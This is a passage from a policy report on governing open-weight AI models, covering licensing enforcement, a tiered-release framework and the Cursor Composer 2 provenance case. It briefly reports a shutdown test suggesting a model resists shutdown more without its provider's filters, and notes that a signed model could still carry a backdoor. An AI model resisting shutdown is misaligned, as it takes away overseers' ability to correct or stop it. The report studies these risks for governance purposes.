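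Competition is harder to measure. Open models can be very cheap, as DeepSeek's $1.19 run shows, and any company with the hardware can offer them, which puts downward pressure on prices. But K3 cost about $12 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) at launch, a price Axios compared to that of Anthropic's mid-tier models. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of advanced open-weight models. They cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of GDP, but this may not apply to open-weight models, because people can't read and repair a file of weights the way they can ordinary software.

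Independence from suppliers became a stronger argument for open weights in June 2026, when the US government made Anthropic cut off Fable for every customer. No government could have done that to a company running K3 on its own machines. But many organizations also want a supplier they can hold responsible, and a downloaded file comes with neither documented handling of data nor someone who is liable if things go wrong. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that banks, hospitals and public agencies need both.

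Baptista reports Moonshot's argument that open models let more organizations inspect their own software, including old, unmaintained systems. The same capability helps attackers, so the net effect depends on who acts faster. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* tries to model this and finds that several of the quantities it needs are unmeasured, including how long defenders take to turn access to a model into working protection. Without those measurements, nobody can say with confidence whether withholding a hacking model would delay attackers more than defenders.

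### What a US license could do about a model posted abroad

If Congress required a release license, Moonshot might want one to sell its own service to Americans. But if it posted its next model from Beijing without a license, the United States would have to act against the people who distribute or use the weights.

| Where the law could act | What it could require | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
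| Hosting sites | American sites remove unlicensed weights | Foreign sites and direct file sharing |
| Cloud providers | American data centers refuse to run the model | Foreign data centers and users with their own hardware |
| Businesses | Companies keep the model out of their work and products | Use that nobody discloses |
| Private users | Nobody keeps or runs a copy | Almost everyone, unless police search private computers |

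Hosting sites are the easiest target because a few of them handle most downloads. Hugging Face and GitHub are American and would have to obey US law, but ModelScope is Chinese and would not. Just one person could download the model there and share it.

Cloud providers offer more control over the largest models. Someone with a copy of K3 still needs a cluster of expensive chips to run it well, and most Americans would have to rent one. A provider could refuse to rent to them, or watch for misuse as a closed developer does. *CyberDualEval*, for example, recorded ten refusals for MiMo V2.6 Pro, an open-weight model, and all ten came from the hosting company's filter. This control weakens as models shrink. If a model as small as gpt-oss could one day hack as well as K3, an attacker could run it at home.

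Most businesses would obey a ban because their customers, insurers and lawyers would insist on it. Banks and hospitals that want an accountable supplier are already cautious. But law-abiding businesses are unlikely to use a model for cyberattacks, so the ban would deprive them of the model's benefits and prevent little harm.

Private copies are the hardest to control, and determined attackers would use them. Many attackers also live outside the United States, where an American license would not affect them. A license could therefore slow a foreign model's spread inside the country, especially if the model is very large, but it could not keep the model from a foreign criminal group or intelligence service.

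Mandatory licensing would burden domestic developers more than foreign ones. If officials refused a license for an American model no better at hacking than K3.1 Pro, Americans who wanted that ability could download the Chinese model instead.

### Tiered release

Several proposals would replace the choice between publishing weights and keeping them private with a series of steps. Özcan and colleagues want a model's openness to depend on how safe its developer can show it to be, so researchers might get access to a risky model before the public, or instead of the public. They observe that one company can currently publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

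Tse and colleagues offer a more detailed scheme. Their framework, published in November 2026, is the work of Concordia AI and Z.ai, which develops open-weight models itself. It sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** The risk is broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or retrains the model for harm. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer releases the model in stages, limits it to vetted users or offers it as a service while it considers publishing the weights.
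- **Red:** The model crosses a line set in advance for dangers such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The developer suspends the release.

A developer chooses a zone by considering where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what a skilled attacker could get it to do, and how well society could withstand the harm. An open-weight model should reach the higher zones at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because its developer cannot intervene after release. Tse and colleagues consider it necessary to test a model by retraining it for harmful uses, as OpenAI did, before releasing its weights.

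Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is their example of a staged release. In August 2026, the company let selected security partners test the model before it widened access and opened the API. It planned to publish the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights. Moonshot's 11 days with K3 had a similar effect, but Moonshot had announced a date for the weights before the government evaluators published their results.

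Like NIST's draft on misuse, the framework leaves the final judgment to each developer. A government could turn it into a licensing requirement by setting the thresholds itself and requiring approval for yellow and red models. It would then need evaluators who can retrain a frontier model as skillfully as its developer, since a weak attempt could make a dangerous model look safe.

The framework also leaves out the risk that open release could make people more likely to lose control of a model, because Tse and colleagues found no substantial evidence of this. Concordia's own shutdown test of a DeepSeek model makes this omission harder to defend. The test covered only one model, but it suggests that a model can be more likely to resist shutdown without its provider's filters.

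Publishing the weights also raises the question of who is responsible for later versions, which Tse and colleagues say remains unsettled when someone alters a model for harmful purposes. They look to hosting sites for much of the oversight that the developer can no longer provide, but note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when people upload altered copies.

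## Tracing where a model came from: the case of Composer 2

On March 19, 2026, Cursor, a San Francisco company formally named Anysphere, released a coding model called Composer 2 for its programming tool. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Outsiders found out within hours, but only because Cursor had left an internal name visible. Voluntary guidelines and licensing rules both depend on people being able to tell where a model came from. Several tools exist for that purpose, but most would have revealed Composer 2's origin only with Cursor's cooperation.

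### What Cursor disclosed, and when

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credited the model's improvement to "our first continued pretraining run," which means further training of an existing model. It did not name that model, so a reader could have assumed it was Cursor's own.

A developer known as Fynn then routed Cursor's network traffic through a program that displayed each request. According to VentureBeat, the model name in one request included "kimi-k2p5-rl," apparently short for Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning. Cursor had blocked this kind of inspection for its previous model, and quickly blocked it again. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, confirmed the connection within hours, and cofounder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi.

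Moonshot responded on March 20 by congratulating Cursor. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation for Composer 2, and that Cursor used the model through the hosting company Fireworks AI under "an authorized commercial partnership."

Robinson also said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest went into Cursor's own training, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). This is the company's own estimate, and it does not show how much of Composer 2's ability came from Kimi.

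The fullest account is the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), which names Kimi K2.5 as the base model and explains the choice. Cursor compared possible base models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about programming, how well they kept track of a program's state, and how efficiently they ran. The team did not list security among these criteria. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush thanked the team behind Kimi K2.5. Cursor also named Kimi K2.5 as the base of its next model, Composer 2.5, on that model's page.

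### What the copyright license required

Moonshot releases its Kimi K2 models under the MIT license, a permissive software license, with one added condition. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original version, which requires a company to "prominently display" the model's name in any product that has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. The license for Kimi K2.5 has the same condition with the newer name. It also covers derivative works, so a company that trains the model further must still comply.

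Cursor was earning about $2 billion a year, according to the newsletter Natural 20. That is roughly $167 million a month, more than eight times the threshold. If the standard license was Cursor's only agreement, the company should have displayed "Kimi K2.5" in its product.

But a copyright owner can give a customer different terms, and the partnership Moonshot described may have included some. Moonshot did not accuse Cursor of a breach. In April, the House Committee on Homeland Security and House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) asked Cursor for its communications with Moonshot and Fireworks about licensing, and for any discussion of whether and when to tell customers about the base model.

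If Moonshot's condition had applied, Cursor would have had to tell every user where Composer 2 came from. But Moonshot can waive the condition, and a product with few users and little revenue can keep its base model secret.

### Model cards and component lists

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to explain what it is for, how the developer tested it and what its limitations are. On Hugging Face, the card starts with a machine-readable header where the developer can name the base model, but the card is evidence only of what the developer chose to write.

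A company that redistributes someone else's model can also use a model card to record where the model came from. In its card for Kimi K2.5, for example, NVIDIA states that a third party developed the model, links to the original card and mentions the modified MIT license.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim et al., 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026.

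| What the developer provided | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit copyright license | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety-specific information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

Nearly every model had a card, but the quality varied widely. The researchers searched the cards for safety-related keywords, a method that cannot distinguish a careful test result from a vague warning. Many developers wrote that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining what they had tested. The developer was the best predictor of how much a card covered, with Meta and Google using more safety terms than Alibaba did for its Qwen models. A model's popularity did not predict coverage.

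None of those four counts measures how many developers named a base model, but Chae and colleagues found that developers rarely disclose in any standard way whether they trained a model on another model's outputs or feedback. They call this the "hidden heritage" problem, because users cannot tell whether a model's safety behavior came from its own developer or from an earlier system.

A component list, or AI bill of materials, records the name, version, supplier and license of each of a model's components in a standard format that software can search. NIST's SP 800-218A recommends keeping such records. A bank with component lists for all its software could search for "Kimi K2.5" and find every product that uses it in minutes, whereas with model cards someone might have to read each one.

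A component list doesn't show whether anything has been left out. Either a model card or a component list would have revealed Composer 2's base if Cursor had filled it in completely, but Cursor had already left Kimi out of its announcement and could have left it out of these documents too. Disclosure had improved only partly by the time of Composer 2.5. handyai noted in *Model Drop* that the launch came without a system card, a longer document on a model's tests and risks, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* lists the model's additional training data as undisclosed.

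### Cryptographic signatures

A developer can sign its weights so that users can check who published them and whether anyone has changed them. The process has six steps:

1. The developer computes a hash of each file, the short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The weights of Kimi K3 take up 1.56 terabytes, but SHA-256, a common hash function, would turn even a file that large into 64 characters.
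2. The developer lists the files and their hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. The developer signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that nobody else has.
4. The developer publishes the weights, the manifest and the signature. It also gives users a matching public key, usually with a certificate that ties the key to the company's name.
5. A user who downloads the model checks the signature with the public key. If the check fails, either somebody changed the manifest or someone else signed it.
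6. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest. A mismatch means that a file is damaged or altered.

A valid signature proves only that the holder of the key signed these exact files, not that the model is safe or that the developer described its history truthfully. A company could put a backdoor in a model, write a false model card and sign both, and every signature check would succeed. The signatures would at least make it hard for the company to deny having published them.

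Fireworks and Cursor could have used a signature from Moonshot to check that their copy of Kimi K2.5 was intact. The signature would not have helped anyone find Kimi inside Composer 2, because further training changes the weights and therefore the hashes. Cursor's customers never received a file to check, since VentureBeat, covering the launch, found no sign that Composer 2 was available outside Cursor.

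*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer et al., 2024) found signatures on about 95% of the files at Maven Central, a library of Java software that requires them, but on very few at Hugging Face, which does not. The share of signed files on Hugging Face may have risen since the Open Source Security Foundation released a signing tool for AI models in April 2025.

### Summaries of training data

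The EU and California both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. These summaries are mainly meant to help copyright owners and the public, but they can also reveal where a model came from.

The European Commission's template for the EU summary has developers list the main types of data, the large public datasets and the websites that supplied the most material. Developers that made their model by modifying another general-purpose model are also asked to name that model. Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies a model usually becomes a provider if it uses at least a third as much computing power as the original developer did. Robinson estimates that Cursor used three times as much as Moonshot, so Cursor would probably have had to name Kimi K2.5 if it offered Composer 2 in Europe. The Commission could not fine anyone for leaving out a summary until August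 2026, five months after the launch.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, covers generative AI systems released to the public since 2022. Developers must post a general description of their training datasets, including the sources or owners, whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information, and whether they bought or licensed it. A company that substantially modifies a system, for example by fine-tuning it, counts as a developer. But the law doesn't require developers to name the base model. Cursor could have described the code it added to the training data without mentioning Kimi, and it may not have known what data Moonshot used to train Kimi.

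Companies disclose little about their training data when they have a choice. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores major developers on 100 indicators of what they tell the public, and in the December 2025 edition, training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least. The 13 companies in that edition averaged about 40 points, down from 58 the year before. The index had changed its indicators and its list of companies, so the drop does not necessarily mean that individual companies had become more secretive. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

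### Testing whether two models are related

Model cards, component lists and data summaries rely on the developer's honesty. Statistical tests run on the model itself can check a claim about its origin.

The most reliable tests compare weights. A layer of a neural network contains thousands of units, and shuffling them doesn't change the model's answers if their connections are rearranged to match. The order of the units depends on the random numbers the developer started with. Fine-tuning changes the weights but normally leaves each unit in its place. If thousands of units in one model each resemble the unit in the same position in another, the two models almost certainly share an origin.

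To turn this into a test, a researcher measures how similar the two models are with their units in the original order. The researcher then shuffles one model's units at random *T* times and measures the similarity after each shuffle. If *k* of the shuffled versions are at least as similar as the original, the result is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*)

A small *p* means the similarity would be very unlikely if the models had started independently. When none of 999 shuffles produces as much similarity as the original order, *p* is 1/1,000.

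*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. Someone trying to hide a model's origin could defeat the simple version by shuffling the model's units before release, so the researchers developed a second test that first matches units by how they respond to the same text. They used it to trace which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

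These tests require the weights of both models. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, but only Cursor and its hosting partners had access to Composer 2's. A regulator with access could run them, and the European Commission's evaluators can now request a model's weights.

Outsiders can only compare outputs. They give both models the same prompts, count how often the models choose the same next word, and check whether the rate is higher than among unrelated models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) tested this method on more than 600 models. When the method flagged a pair as related, it was right 90% to 95% of the time, and it found 80% to 90% of the related pairs. The largest models tested had about 4 billion parameters, while Kimi K2.5 has about 1 trillion, and Cursor trained Composer 2 far more heavily than is usual for an adapted model.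 The method might have pointed to Kimi, but its result would have been weaker evidence than a comparison of weights.

The table compares what each tool would have revealed about Composer 2.

| Tool | What it can establish | Would it have revealed Kimi K2.5? |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | What the developer says about the model | Only if Cursor chose to name it |
| Component list | What the developer says the model contains | Only if Cursor listed it and shared the list |
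| Signature | Who signed a file, and that it is unchanged | No |
| EU data summary | What the developer says about its data and base model | Probably, if the duty applied and Cursor complied |
| California data summary | What the developer says about its datasets | Probably not |
| Comparison of weights | Whether two models share an origin | Almost certainly, for someone with both sets of weights |
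| Comparison of outputs | Whether two models behave unusually alike | Possibly |

Fynn used none of them. The internal name was a strong clue, but engineers can call a model anything they like, and it was Cursor's confirmation that settled the question. Fynn joked that Cursor should have renamed the model, and a company that did so might have kept the secret much longer.

### Why guidelines and licenses both need provenance

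Cursor had more than 50,000 business customers by April 2026, according to the House committees' letter. Suppose Moonshot had discovered that Kimi K2.5 sometimes wrote code with a particular security flaw. Moonshot could have published a warning, as the voluntary guidelines recommend, and alerted Fireworks and Cursor directly. But before Fynn's discovery, a Cursor customer who read the public warning would have had no reason to think it applied to Composer 2. Cursor would have had to pass the warning on, revealing the connection to Kimi K2.5 that it had left out of its announcement.

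A licensing agency would have the same difficulty. If it refused a license for a model and someone released a retrained version under a new name, the agency would have to discover that one came from the other before it could act.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee published the results of their joint investigation in November. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already common in American business but that much of their use was hard to track. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing because they downloaded the models and ran them themselves. Spending figures are therefore a poor measure of how widely companies use such models. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that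 replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, so a company that discovers a problem after deployment may have to keep using the model for some time.

Knowing a model's origin is not enough to tell whether it is dangerous. The committees treat Chinese origin as a risk in itself, but they also found that running the models on American servers greatly reduces the chance of sending users' data to China. Cursor's training may also have removed some of Kimi's problems and added others. A customer who knows the base model can look up the relevant tests and warnings, but somebody still has to test the finished product.

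It is also hard to trace Composer 2's origins back further than Kimi K2.5. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists no training code and leaves the base model undefined. In their April letter, the House committees cited allegations by American developers that Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with American models. If Moonshot trained Kimi on those answers, Composer 2 was shaped partly by American models too. Comparing weights would not reveal this, because Kimi and the American models would have started training from different random numbers.

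### Trade secrets, copyright and small developers

Companies object that provenance rules would force them to reveal trade secrets. xAI sued California over AB 2013 in December 2025, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and violated its right to free speech. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, partly because xAI had not identified specifically enough which secrets it would have to reveal.

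The objection has some force for training data, since choosing and cleaning data is a large part of what distinguishes one model from another. It is much weaker for the name of a base model. Cursor published Kimi's name along with a detailed account of its own training methods, and kept selling the product. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor initially left the name out because its valuation of nearly $30 billion rested on its reputation as an AI research company. Wanting to look more original does not justify legal protection for secrecy. A company with a real secret to protect could give the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only the base model's name.

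Disclosure can still hurt a company. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told the House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceX, which bought the company in August. A smaller company could not afford to train such a model and might prefer not to disclose its base model.

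Copyright exposure is a more serious worry for developers. A developer that lists a collection of pirated books gives their authors evidence for a lawsuit, so a duty to disclose may encourage vague descriptions such as "publicly available text." Copyright owners reply that they cannot enforce their rights without knowing who used their work, and helping them do so is one purpose of the EU summary. A safety rule could avoid most of this dispute by requiring less disclosure, since Cursor's customers needed the model's name, not a list of the books Moonshot had used, to pass on a warning about Kimi K2.5.

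The burden on small developers depends on how much a rule requires. Chae and colleagues acknowledge that mandatory disclosures are often burdensome without informing anyone, as with privacy notices that few people read. They reply that most readers of model cards are developers with the skill to use them, and that a short list of important items is better than a long form. The company that fine-tunes a model for pharmacists could name its base model and describe the data it added in an afternoon. It could not reconstruct the base model's training data, which is a good reason to limit its duty to documenting its own changes and linking to the original developer's documents, as the EU does.

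Even accurate documentation can get lost when someone copies or alters a model and uploads it again. Chae and colleagues suggest that developers sign their model cards and that hosting sites automatically copy information about a model's origin to later versions. That would spare small developers most of the work, though someone who uploads a copy as a new model could still omit its history.
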